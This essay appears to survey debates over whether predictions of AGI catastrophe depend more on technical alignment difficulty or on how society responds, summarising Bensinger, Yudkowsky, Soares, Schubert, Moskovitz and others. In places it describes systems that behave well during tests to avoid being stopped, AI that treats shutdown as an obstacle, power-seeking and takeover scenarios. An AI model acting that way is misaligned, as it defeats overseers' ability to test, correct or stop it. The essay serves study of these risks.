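# Technical difficulty and societal response in arguments about AGI catastrophe

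## The argument for AGI catastrophe and the dispute over its emphasis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including science and engineering. The leading AI companies openly aim to build it. Some researchers expect that if the companies succeed, humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over the future. Either outcome is often called "AGI ruin".

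A prediction of AGI catastrophe combines claims about machines (how capable they will become, what they will aim at) with claims about people (whether companies will slow down, whether governments will step in). People who take the danger seriously disagree about which claims the argument mainly depends on, and the answer affects how confident anyone should be in the prediction. If it depends mostly on how humans will behave in a situation they have never faced, there is a case for being less confident in it.

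### The terms

AGI requires breadth as well as strength. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, reasons only about board positions. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the more demanding example of matching a smart human across all the scientific work that people do in a hard science. MIRI is a California nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for two decades and is among the most pessimistic groups on the subject.

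The alignment problem is the technical problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Even very simple systems show this problem. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) recounts an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. The experimenter, Ofria, wanted to keep mutants from replicating faster than their parents, so he measured each one in an isolated test environment and deleted the fast ones. Organisms evolved that paused replication during the test and resumed it outside. Ofria then randomized the inputs to make the test harder to detect. The organisms evolved to perform the behaviors that sped up replication only some of the time, and some passed the test.

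Definitions of alignment differ over whose goals an AI must serve. The glossary in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, defines it in terms of systems that reliably pursue human values and interests. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) requires only that developers can robustly direct a superintelligent AI at intended objectives. An AI that faithfully carried out a tyrant's plans would therefore be aligned under MIRI's definition but not under the survey's.

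The deployment problem is how to use and contain AGI so that no one, including less careful developers, causes a catastrophe with it. Suppose one company builds a system it has good reason to trust, while six competitors are a few months behind and test less carefully. The company's success doesn't prevent the other six from causing a catastrophe. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) describes the dilemma that moving too fast could lead to catastrophe, while moving too slowly could allow someone less cautious to cause one.

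Societal response covers what companies, governments, experts and the public do about AI risk. Examples include a government banning training runs above a certain size and a company holding back a product for three more months of tests. A parliament that looks into the risk and does nothing is also responding.

P(doom) is a person's overall probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made deep learning possible, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent, according to The Ethics Centre. MIRI quotes him as putting the existential threat at more than 50 percent in April 2024. Carlsmith's figure was about 5 percent in 2021, and he raised it to more than 10 percent a year later.

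These numbers are not directly comparable. Carlsmith's covers only catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and only up to 2070. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) covers the next few thousand years. It counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as doom, but not a world in which AIs govern and people still run their own private lives.

### The argument in five steps

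The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard statement of the case, with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, answered that people actually expect ruin because many lines of evidence together make it more probable, not because of a crisp deduction. A list of steps therefore simplifies the case, but it is useful here because it shows which steps depend on what people do.

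1. People build AI systems far more capable than humans at science, engineering and strategy. (About both AI and people.)
2. The goals of these systems are not reliably the ones their developers intended. (Mostly about AI, partly about people.)
3. In pursuing their goals, the systems try to gain resources and control. (About AI.)
4. Nobody prevents this, or corrects it in time. (About both, and the step where people matter most.)
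5. Humanity dies out, or permanently loses control over its future. (Mostly about AI.)

Capability depends partly on science, since there may be barriers that nobody can get past, and partly on money and permission. Carlsmith covers these in separate premises, one that powerful planning systems become possible and affordable, and another that there are strong incentives to build them. Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity might survive, and they too separate a scientific barrier from a ban on research. They concede that the distinction is not always clear, because if progress stalls when funding ends and researchers' norms discourage the work, the case could fit either category.

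The claim about goals is societal as well as technical, because progress in the technical work depends on how much of it people fund. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) states that nobody can yet say whether alignment is achievable, and that the answer will depend greatly on what people do now, including how much they invest in safety research.

Newcomers are least familiar with the step from having goals to seeking control, which does not require malice. MIRI gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that captures pieces and limits its opponent's options because doing so helps it win. Similarly, a system with almost any long-term goal in the real world is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, controls more resources and faces less interference. Humans who might switch it off or change its goals are therefore obstacles. Whether a given AI will reason this way and act on it is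 a question about the AI.

Human decisions matter most in preventing or correcting the problem. Carlsmith points out that people need not use a technology unsafely just because it is hard to make safe. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed up, we would expect people to avoid flying and few to die in crashes. People would not buy house-cleaning robots that might kill the cat. Failures are also expensive. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion in direct costs.

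Carlsmith gives both technical and human reasons why developers might release an AI that would seek power. The dangerous systems he has in mind behave well enough to be useful and attractive, and they may behave well during tests precisely because a bad result would keep them from being released. Developers would get the profit or strategic advantage, while the risk would fall on everyone. Developers decide whether to deploy, but they do so on evidence that the system itself may have distorted. After release, people can stop a misbehaving system only if they notice the misbehavior and have a shutdown method that works, and a more capable system makes both harder.

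The last step, from lost control to catastrophe, depends mainly on how large the gap in ability is and what goals the systems have. It also contains the value judgment that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith lists this as a separate premise rather than treating it as true by definition.

### The exchange of April 2023

Bensinger's list had ten entries. It began with the power of general intelligence and the claim that any plan strong enough to achieve something extremely hard is dangerous, whatever sort of mind produces it. Other entries covered how much the products of current methods differ from human minds, how soon AGI might come (five or fifteen years seemed possible to him), the lack of any known way to align it, the poor record of complex safety-critical software, and the opacity of trained models. In the eighth entry, on society's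 response, Bensinger wrote that neither the machine-learning field nor the larger world was taking the matter seriously as of that month. He added that people could obviously change this, and referred readers to longer essays for his explanation of why they had not.

Stefan Schubert, a philosopher who has written widely on effective altruism, praised the list but noted that nine of its ten reasons concerned the nature of AI systems and one, which Bensinger discussed in less detail, concerned the societal response. Schubert thought the list worked better as a case for taking the risk seriously than as a case for expecting ruin.

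Nine to one is the right count of the headings, but the entries themselves divide less cleanly. The seventh, on software, relies partly on the claim that careful developers must make their systems robust while outpacing a large pool of less careful competitors.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work, had the intuition that MIRI's argument is "almost more about sociology than computer science/security", because it assumes that people will react too late, refuse to give up benefits and fail to coordinate. He thought this was a big part of why the argument struck people as overconfident.

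Schubert found too little about society in the list, while Moskovitz found that the argument depends mostly on assumptions about society. Both complaints can be right if the list leaves most of those assumptions unstated.

Bensinger replied to both men in a post titled with his thesis, *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment, not about society*. He accepted Schubert's count. He disagreed with Moskovitz, saying that he had no strong or complicated views about society and could expect failure without them because the task facing humanity looked so large and strange.

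Moskovitz then objected to the categories. He regarded the deployment problem as part of the societal response, and mentioned race dynamics, regulation, safety-testing norms and decisions about what to open-source. Bensinger answered that he had not meant to divide the subject into three topics. If title length didn't matter, he wrote, he would have used a title saying that the argument mostly rests on the alignment and deployment problems being "difficult and/or weird and novel", rather than on strong claims about society.

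### Importance, uncertainty and emphasis

Some of the disagreement came from conflating three questions: which factor matters more to the outcome, which is more uncertain, and which a speaker should stress.

The answers can differ even in ordinary cases. Suppose a warehouse has bad wiring and the town has a fire brigade. The brigade may well determine whether the building survives a fire, and its behavior may be entirely predictable if everyone knows the station closes at six. An inspector writing to the owner will discuss the wiring, because that is what the owner can fix.

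For AI, a factor is important if changing it would change the outcome. Cappelen and colleagues describe four routes to survival, any one of which would be enough: a scientific barrier, a ban, AI systems whose goals give them no reason to destroy humanity, or reliable detection and disabling of the ones that try. A ban is entirely a societal response, and reliable detection takes money and vigilance as well as technique. Either the societal response or a technical surprise could therefore decide the outcome. Judging which matters more requires a view about how much each could plausibly change.

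Moskovitz and Bensinger disagree about where the greater uncertainty lies. Moskovitz thinks social behavior is the unpredictable part. Bensinger says uncertainty about the societal response is one of the largest reasons he still has any hope, but he thinks uncertainty about the difficulty of alignment is plausibly a larger one. He argues that there is a huge amount of direct evidence about how nations behave, whereas no number of failed attempts at alignment can rule out that somebody finds a working method tomorrow. He says he would still bet strongly against that happening.

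Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the minefield essay and co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, combines the answers differently. In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky, by then at the AI company Anthropic, said that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible. He still put the odds of things going well at roughly even if the recklessness continued. Those odds already assume a poor response, so most of the remaining doubt must be about something else, presumably how the technology itself turns out.

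The right emphasis depends on the speaker's purpose. A warning states what will happen unless people act, while an all-things-considered prediction also has to account for what people will probably do. Schubert's criticism was that Bensinger's list read like a warning, although its title presented it as a prediction. MIRI's later statement of the case has a similar balance. Four of its five main points are about superintelligent AI, and the fifth is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if no such response comes in the near term. This figure is conditional, so it differs from an overall p(doom), which would also depend on how likely the response is and how much danger would remain if it came.

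## The case that the technical problem carries the argument

Rob Bensinger, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that AGI ruin follows mostly from facts about the technology. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and Soares is its president. All three accept that people's choices matter, but they argue that anyone who shares their beliefs about AI needs only a few unremarkable beliefs about people to conclude that catastrophe is very likely.

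### Bensinger's ten reasons

Bensinger's April 2023 list covers how capable AGI will be, what it will do with its abilities, whether people can steer and inspect it, and how people are responding.

Bensinger expects AGI to overtake human scientists immediately or very soon after it arrives. Evolution never selected human brains for astrophysics. The ability came as a by-product, and people still struggle to multiply two modest numbers in their heads. Engineers can optimize a machine for science directly and then give it more computing power. In Go, AI went from being unable to win a match against the weakest professionals to being unbeatable within about a year. Bensinger calls his claim disjunctive because any one of several advantages, such as speed, mathematical skill or extra hardware, might be enough to put AI ahead. The more comfortable expectation, that AI will match a good human scientist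 and stay near that level while society adjusts, is conjunctive in his view because it requires several things to hold at once. The date of AGI's arrival matters less to him. He wrote that AGI fifty years away would still be the largest single risk, although news that it was two hundred years away would make him an optimist.

Three more reasons concern what the systems will do. Bensinger asks readers to imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, knowing only that it would achieve something far beyond current science, such as running a fast working copy of a human brain on a computer. He thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because a plan that powerful involves acquiring many dangerous abilities and usually benefits from seizing resources and removing opponents. He argues that current training methods produce systems more like these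 random plans than like a community of brilliant humans. In his view, human plans are safer because of complicated machinery in human brains, and raising an AI like a child would not give it that machinery.

The step from possible plans to actual systems is open to dispute. Someone can agree that most plans for copying a brain would be deadly and still expect a system trained on vast amounts of human writing to choose the sort of plan a human would. Bensinger replies that a system can model humans without resembling them, just as people can model clouds without being clouds. His reply explains how training on human text could fail to produce humanlike goals, but not how likely that failure is.

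Four of Bensinger's reasons concern the difficulty of controlling AI. Bensinger had seen little progress on alignment over the previous decade. Complex software tends to fail in ways its makers never expected, and robust versions of a program usually lag far behind fragile ones. Developers can train a model's behavior, but they cannot directly design the properties they want inside it. They also cannot use real cases of an AI killing people to train a model not to do so. Bensinger also describes abilities that a civilization ought to have before it deploys such a system, such as being able to inspect an AI that is developing nanotechnology and confirm that it is thinking only about a specific room.

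The reason about society comes eighth, between the poor record of complex software and the opacity of trained models. In it Bensinger also complained that most people who took the risk somewhat seriously wanted experimental proof of danger before they would worry. He called that a lethal method to use with machines smarter than people. He explained in a long footnote that the danger feels abstract, that people compare it with things they already know, and that researchers who change their minds seldom tell colleagues because they don't want to look strange. All this describes opinion in 2023, chiefly among researchers. Bensinger did not try to forecast what governments would do once AGI was close.

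A month later, Bensinger wrote a version with premises for Chalmers that shows society's role more exactly. He argues that, without breakthroughs in alignment, AGIs will not value human survival and will want to kill all humans if they can. He also argues that, without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will scale up early AGIs until they are able to kill everyone. Society's only role in this argument is as a possible rescuer, through global coordination, but he thinks neither kind of breakthrough is likely before someone invents AGI.

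Bensinger also separates two claims about developers. One is that the least informed and least careful people will build dangerous systems. The other, which he calls much stronger, is that even the most safety-conscious people will fail if they build AGI powerful enough to protect the world from other AGIs. If the stronger claim is right, it hardly matters which company builds such an AGI first or how careful its managers are.

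### Strong claims about AI, weak claims about people

Bensinger calls a claim weak when very little has to be true for it to hold. His example in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* is that if fifty random large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one of them would. Believing this requires no knowledge of any particular company.

If each of fifty companies has a 95 percent chance of holding back, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.95 to the fiftieth power, or about 8 percent. So at least one company would probably go ahead, even though each is very unlikely to. But if each company has a 99 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all fifty do rises to about 61 percent. Companies also do not decide independently when the same law binds all of them.

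The example assumes that fifty companies are able to build AGI. Bensinger defends this partly on technical grounds, arguing that AGI does not need a planet-sized computer and that hardware and software improve and spread by default. A treaty on computer chips could change that. But Yudkowsky's pessimism does not depend on there being many reckless companies. In a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2021, he said that humanity would be vastly safer if only two decision-makers could ever build AGI, but he still put survival in that world below 50 percent. Since he would expect ruin even with almost all the careless competitors gone, most of his pessimism must come from the difficulty of alignment.

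Bensinger gives social facts some weight. Two people might disagree about how readily Larry Page of Google or Mark Zuckerberg of Meta would put the world at risk, and so about whether a careful AGI project would have eight months or twelve to carry out a "pivotal act", MIRI's term for using AGI to stop other AGIs from destroying the world. In his view, someone can be wrong by four months and still be right about the outcome. He also grants that the difficulty of alignment depends partly on people. If other groups would use AGI recklessly, the careful group needs a system powerful enough to stop them, and a more powerful system is harder to align.

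### Anti-predictions about governments

In the same conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky to set out his beliefs about how governments would respond to AI. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would expect him to know that. Ngo suggested that Yudkowsky must at least rule out deep cooperation between the United States and China before AI had caused any disasters. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that nothing like that had ever happened and that he was generally skeptical of political events going better than any before them.

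Bensinger calls this kind of statement an anti-prediction, a claim only that one specific, unusual thing will not happen. For example, someone who knows nothing about how a lottery works can confidently say that ticket 48,213 will not win. Bensinger's own anti-prediction is that humanity is not a coordinated "super-agent" that raises its effort to match the importance and difficulty of each problem. He adds that if it were, people would already have noticed. Such a civilization would start early on a problem as large as AGI and leave plenty of margin.

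When Ngo pressed him, Yudkowsky went beyond anti-predictions. The best government response he could point to was the effort by the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid nuclear war, which included a direct line between their leaders. He treated this as an upper bound on the cooperation anyone could hope for. He also put the chance above 50 percent that any particular government, such as the American or the British one, would prepare for AGI no better than governments prepared for the mortgage defaults of 2007. That is an ordinary forecast about governments and could turn out wrong. Ngo accused him of choosing the pessimistic reading of history, since governments have also restricted new technologies at enormous cost because of small risks. (They argued about COVID-19 too, and Yudkowsky conceded that the lockdowns had surprised him.)

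An anti-prediction is riskier the more it excludes. Predicting that Washington and Beijing will not sign a particular treaty by a particular year is fairly safe, but predicting that no adequate response will occur is much riskier. The second prediction excludes a treaty, a series of smaller restrictions, a joint halt by the leading companies and anything else people might think of. It is as safe as predicting that a single lottery ticket will lose only if hardly any of those responses would work. Bensinger and Yudkowsky believe that hardly any would, because of their views on alignment.

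### Why an uncertain response might still leave ruin likely

Schubert objected that someone who is unsure how society will respond should also be unsure about ruin. Bensinger agreed that this uncertainty is in tension with confidence about ruin, but gave several reasons why it does not lower his estimate of the probability of ruin by much.

Nobody can call a response inadequate without first knowing what the problem requires. If alignment is easy, it doesn't matter how few people work on it. Someone who sees no need for a slowdown won't be troubled that governments have set no ceiling on large training runs. Bensinger gave this as a reason for discussing the technology first and at greater length. It justifies the layout of his list, but it doesn't show that the technology matters more to the outcome. Whether a response is adequate depends on both what the problem requires and what people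 do about it, so a forecast needs an estimate of each.

His main argument is that when survival requires civilization to do something very hard, or very unlike anything it has done before, one can be fairly confident that it won't happen, even without knowing which government will balk or which negotiation will fail. Suppose that survival needs a response of strength 90 on a scale of 100, and that any strength from 0 to 60 seems equally likely. A forecaster would then be almost sure that the response will be too weak, despite being very unsure how strong it will be.

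If there is a one-in-four chance that alignment is easier and a response of 30 on the same scale would be enough, the chance of survival rises from almost nothing to about 12 percent, because half of the expected responses reach 30. Doubt about society's response affects the forecast only when there is also some doubt about the technical difficulty. This supports Bensinger's thesis, because the confidence in ruin comes from confidence that such a strong response is required. It also means that he can be no more confident about the outcome than he is about the difficulty of alignment.

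Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that partial efforts to stop AI research achieve little. Stopping one coal plant leaves slightly less carbon dioxide in the air, but in his view shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of people, because the remaining researchers would reach superintelligence slightly later and everyone would still die. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and a law in one country would leave other countries free to continue. He concludes that only an enforced worldwide ban can work.

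According to MIRI, the ban would require governments to identify everyone working on advanced AI, track the specialized hardware, confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites and agree in advance on how to order a shutdown. MIRI itself calls the ban "a large ask".

History gives this argument some support, but Yudkowsky himself supplies an important counterexample. In the 1940s and 1950s, he writes, some people thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union hated each other and still cooperated on a system that slowed the weapons' spread for decades. Yudkowsky uses the case to show that a ban on superintelligence is possible. It also shows that an observer in 1950 could have confidently predicted failure because the task demanded so much, and been largely wrong. Bensinger similarly concedes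 that demanding tasks can succeed, noting that NASA usually launches its rockets successfully even though many parts must work at the same time.

Bensinger's remaining argument is that delaying superintelligence would probably not prevent catastrophe. He says his concern allows for real uncertainty about whether people will panic and ban things. In *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* he guesses that a panic might delay superintelligence by five years, or, amazingly, twenty. But even if it came in 2055 rather than 2035, he would still very much expect catastrophe, because someone would still have to align it. This argument, too, works only if alignment is hard, in this case too hard for two extra decades of research to solve. MIRI thinks it is that hard, and writes that the work could easily take multiple generations of researchers.

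### One real try

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) gives Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking alignment is so hard. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in every ability. Yudkowsky argues that humanity gets one real try at aligning it, because a bad enough failure leaves nobody to try again.

Two of his examples come from NASA. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the engineers lost their ability to fix mistakes from Earth. Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months in space and exploded when the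 engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not faithfully reproduce those conditions, even though NASA understood the relevant physics far better than anyone understands what happens inside an AI model.

For AI, the corresponding gap is between systems too weak to kill everyone and systems strong enough to do so. Researchers can safely experiment only on the weak ones. A method that works on them may fail on a system that really could take over, especially if that system can tell that it could. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

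Several alignment researchers accept that there will be a first critical try but expect to learn a lot from weaker AIs beforehand, and to have those AIs do much of the safety work. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the disagreement is then about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still hold for stronger ones. The examples cannot settle that, and Viking 1 is a slightly awkward choice, since it landed on Mars and worked for years before the fatal update. But the stakes are also different, because NASA could tolerate losing Mars Observer, while a success rate that is respectable for space probes would be terrible odds for everyone on Earth.

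### What Soares thinks must go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), posted under the name So8res, Soares gave a fuller account of what survival would take. He argued that most possible futures are ruinous and that survival requires many things to go right together. People had kept telling him that he seemed to believe the reverse, that catastrophe was a narrow target humanity would somehow hit. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90 percent, not counting deliberate misuse.

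His conditions fall under three headings:

- In the world at large, there has to be some way of using early AGI to prevent catastrophe, and a leading organization has to know of it and accept it. That organization needs enough time, which probably means having no rival for several years or having only cautious ones. No government can blunder in and stop the rescue.
- In technical work, alignment researchers have to be central to how developers build and use AGI. They must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and they must work productively. Their results have to build on one another, or else they need a great deal of time. Much of this has to happen before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying a misaligned one.
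- Inside organizations, the first teams to reach AGI have to care about alignment in a sensible way. Their managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under immense pressure. Staff have to spot warning signs and may need a lot of influence to get anyone to act on them. The teams must not split up or leak the technology, and it helps if they have kept their earlier insights secret too.

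Soares's list has about fifteen main conditions, and roughly ten concern how people and organizations behave. Even the heading on technical work begins with an organizational condition, that alignment researchers have a central place in AGI development. Soares calls the list a toy model. He notes that a good enough technical solution could make up for poor teamwork or weak coordination, and that the conditions are correlated, so one shouldn't simply multiply their probabilities.

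Soares attributes the correlation mainly to human competence, which he thinks is low almost everywhere. He says the single variable that could bring down his whole argument is "whether humanity's going to rapidly become much more competent about AGI" than about everything else. A commenter called titotal objected that Soares had left out a premise, that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. Bensinger replied with reasons to expect AI to overtake humans, which he later put in his list. The omitted premise is purely technical, and Soares had treated it as too obvious to state.

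### Whether the claims about society are really weak

A list made up mostly of social conditions fits awkwardly with the thesis that the argument needs only weak claims about society. Part of the difficulty is that an argument can depend heavily on an unsurprising claim. Suppose an engineer predicts that a bridge will collapse on Friday, when a convoy of heavy trucks is due to cross it. The engineer assumes that the town council will leave the bridge open. Given the council's record, that may be a safe assumption, but the prediction fails if the council closes the bridge. Soares's argument depends in the same way on his low opinion of human competence. He expects people to handle AGI about as well as he thinks they handle other things, which is unsurprising, but by his own account the conclusion would fail without that claim.

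Despite this, Bensinger's thesis holds if it means only that the argument requires no detailed or surprising theory of politics, which is roughly what his preferred longer title says. The stronger claim that the conclusion hardly depends on society does not hold.

The example of the fifty companies also makes the social claims look more modest than they are. It requires only that somebody be careless, and among fifty companies somebody probably will be. But a prediction of ruin also requires that no careful company, government or coalition prevent it in time. That is a much stronger claim about people, unless alignment is so hard that even the most careful group would fail. Bensinger believes it is that hard, so his argument rests on the technical claim and he doesn't need to predict how careful anyone will be.

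If alignment is only moderately hard, a well-run organization with a two-year lead might succeed. The outcome would then depend on the organizational factors Soares lists: whether managers can recognize a real solution, whether worried staff are listened to, and whether the technology leaks. Anyone who still predicted ruin with 90 percent confidence would need a strong theory of why every serious attempt would fail.

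MIRI offers part of such a theory. It doubts that even a well-funded crash program could identify the methods that would not kill everyone, and it calls this an organizational and bureaucratic problem as well as a technical one. MIRI argues that only an expert could choose the right experts from a crowd of people with strong incentives to oversell their own proposals. The program would also have to answer only to people willing to reject every proposal if necessary, and MIRI thinks there are too few of them. This is plausible, but it is a substantial claim about how institutions work, and a much stronger one than that humanity is not a super-agent.

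### The view since 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the view its current form in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, identifies three premises that the book argues for at length: that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and that all existing plans for preventing this are clearly doomed.

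The book's title is a conditional that states what happens if someone builds superintelligence but leaves open whether anyone will. This separates the technical and social claims more cleanly than Bensinger's list did. The first two premises are about AI, and the authors are very confident in them. The third is partly technical and partly social, because a plan can fail for technical reasons or because people will not carry it out. The authors treat whether humanity stops in time as a separate question, and that is the outcome they want to influence.

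According to the page *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* on the book's website, policymakers in Washington often assume that AI companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry often say that regulation will fix the problem. The page cites Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk pretty high but argued that a higher risk makes humanity more likely to rally against it. Soares had described the same pattern in 2022, writing that technical people imagine policy is in good hands and policy people imagine the same about the technical work. According to the website, governments had not mustered anything close to a serious response as of August 2025.

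The website gives a more hopeful account of what leaders would do if they were convinced of the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* says that leaders who expected themselves and their children to die would sincerely keep a treaty and help to enforce it. It leaves open whether leaders will be convinced. *Will there be warning shots?* does not count on an accident to persuade them. It says that warning signs are unlikely to be clear, and that clearer ones would help much more if humanity started preparing now.

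This pessimism is narrower than what Soares expressed in 2022, when he blamed a general lack of competence, which nobody can fix quickly. If the main obstacle is that leaders do not yet believe in the danger, the response could change within a few years as beliefs change. Yudkowsky's opinion of politicians has also improved. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he recounts telling people who asked about a proposed national ban on new data centers that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data center abroad. They later added a restriction on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He was amazed that his words might have had any effect, and wrote that some politicians were far more sensible than he had once believed.

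In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) told donors that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research, and that it had since turned to raising the alarm. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (MIRI, 2026) describes its work since a change of strategy in 2024 as informing policymakers and the public about the need for a global halt. This shift is consistent with the technical view, because people who think alignment may take generations have little chance of solving it before someone builds superintelligence, but they can still try to persuade governments to stop anyone from building it.

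## The case that the societal response deserves more weight

Stefan Schubert, Dustin Moskovitz and AI forecasting researcher Matthew Barnett think that predictions of AGI ruin give too little weight to how people will respond to the danger. None of them dismisses the danger, but they object to inferring from "this technology could kill everyone" that "it probably will". Companies, legislatures and voters will act as the technology develops, and they will have seen at least some of the evidence that alarmed the forecaster.

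### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Schubert argued that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them. He called this tendency sleepwalk bias because such forecasters in effect assume that humanity will sleepwalk into the disaster. His examples included Marx's belief that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution, and fears about the Y2K bug.

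He proposed two main causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than predicting how people will react to it, which requires guessing who will notice the problem, what they will be willing to give up and whether their measures will work. Leaving these guesses out of a forecast, though tempting, amounts to assuming that people won't react, which is rarely the best guess.

The other cause is that people mistake warnings for predictions. Suppose a town's reservoir is 60 percent full and falling by two points a week. An engineer warns that if the town carries on as usual, the reservoir will be empty in thirty weeks and the chance of dry taps is 95 percent. Rationing water and piping more in from the next valley would cut that chance to 2 percent, and the engineer is 90 percent sure that the council will do both once mud shows at the reservoir's edges. The engineer's prediction takes the council's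 likely behavior into account, so it puts the chance of dry taps at 0.1 × 95 plus 0.9 × 2, or about 11 percent.

The engineer can truthfully report either number from the same measurements. A resident who hears "95 percent" and sells the house has mistaken the warning for a prediction. The engineer can make the same mistake after repeating the higher number for months.

The prediction would be very different if the engineer thought the council only 30 percent likely to act. The chance of dry taps would then be about 67 percent. Schubert's objection to the ten reasons that MIRI published in April 2023 applies in both cases, because someone who expects society to fail is also relying on a view about society and ought to argue for it.

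A commenter compared Schubert's claim about bias to a "law" of the cartoonist Scott Adams, that humanity always avoids a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Schubert replied that he was offering only one reason to think forecasts are too gloomy. He accepted that people sometimes do sleepwalk into disaster, and that stronger considerations might mean the usual view of existential risk is too optimistic overall. He later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely, including a danger that is hard to observe, and thought this might describe AGI. Another commenter noted that testing whether the bias is real would require a representative sample of past warnings, which would be hard to gather.

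Schubert was also unsure whether the bias affects people who study existential risk. He wrote that it would be unsurprising if they shared such a common bias, but that they have thought a great deal about these questions and may have overcome it, or even overcorrected.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

If an engineer predicts that a town will run out of water, and this persuades the council to ration it, the taps keep running and the prediction turns out wrong because people believed it. Schubert thinks such self-defeating predictions may explain why people predict disasters instead of just warning of them.

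He argues that a conditional warning such as "If nobody acts, there will be a disaster" may alarm nobody, because everyone knows that somebody will act. A listener can accept the warning and still leave the work to others. But someone who says "there will probably be a disaster" has already accounted for other people's efforts and expects them to fall short. A listener who believes that has a reason to do more than they had planned.

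Speakers who want action have a motive to present warnings as predictions, and some may do it without noticing. Schubert thought that people in practice do not keep warnings and predictions separate, and that the resulting statements are too pessimistic as forecasts.

This also makes the record of people who predict disasters harder to interpret. When a predicted disaster fails to happen, the danger may have been imaginary, or the prediction may have helped remove it. A series of failed predictions is good evidence that the forecasters misjudged what people would do, but weaker evidence that they misjudged the danger.

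Schubert applied the same reasoning to optimism. Legislators who hear that humanity reliably averts the disasters it foresees may assume that somebody else is dealing with this one. He wrote that even if sleepwalk bias does distort forecasts of existential risk, it would be dangerous to let that reduce efforts to prevent it, because the stakes are enormous and few people were working on the problem. A lower probability of catastrophe slightly weakens the case for effort, but people cannot safely treat it as a reason to stop if the probability is low only because they are expected to work hard.

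### From an uncertain response to an uncertain outcome

Moskovitz goes further than Schubert, since he regards the argument for ruin, including the deployment problem, as largely a forecast of how people will behave. *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* quotes his explanation that this makes the argument seem overconfident because sociology "is not predictable, or at least isn't believed to be". The second half of that remark concerns how the argument comes across, since an argument can seem overconfident because its audience underestimates how predictable governments are.

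Schubert put the complaint as an argument he thought many people would make. They would say that whether AI leads to doom depends on the societal response, which is uncertain. They would conclude that it is uncertain whether AI will lead to doom, and that the probability of doom is not very high.

The two premises are hard to deny, but the last clause is doubtful because an outcome with a 90 percent probability is still uncertain. Schubert himself noted that the tension between doubt about society and confidence in doom depends on how much of each a person has. He also told Bensinger that "people will rise to the occasion" was one of the key arguments against his view, so a list of reasons for expecting ruin should answer it.

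Bensinger again replied that this uncertainty gives him hope but leaves the odds poor, because the more likely responses would mostly buy time. He added that a panicked ban could make things worse in some cases. In the reservoir example, this would be like rationing and the extra water cutting the chance of dry taps only from 95 to 85 percent. If the council were 90 percent likely to act, the overall chance would then be 86 percent. Two people who agree on how likely the council is to act could still make very different predictions because they disagree about how much its measures would help.

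Bensinger also saw no point in giving society equal space just because it was important, and he asked his critics which crucial specifics he had left out. Barnett supplied some that November.

### Barnett against an inattentive humanity

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) argued that many stories about AI catastrophe assume "an inattentive humanity" that never passes substantial safety rules, unless a small group of researchers unexpectedly saves the day. He credited Schubert with making many of the same points in 2016.

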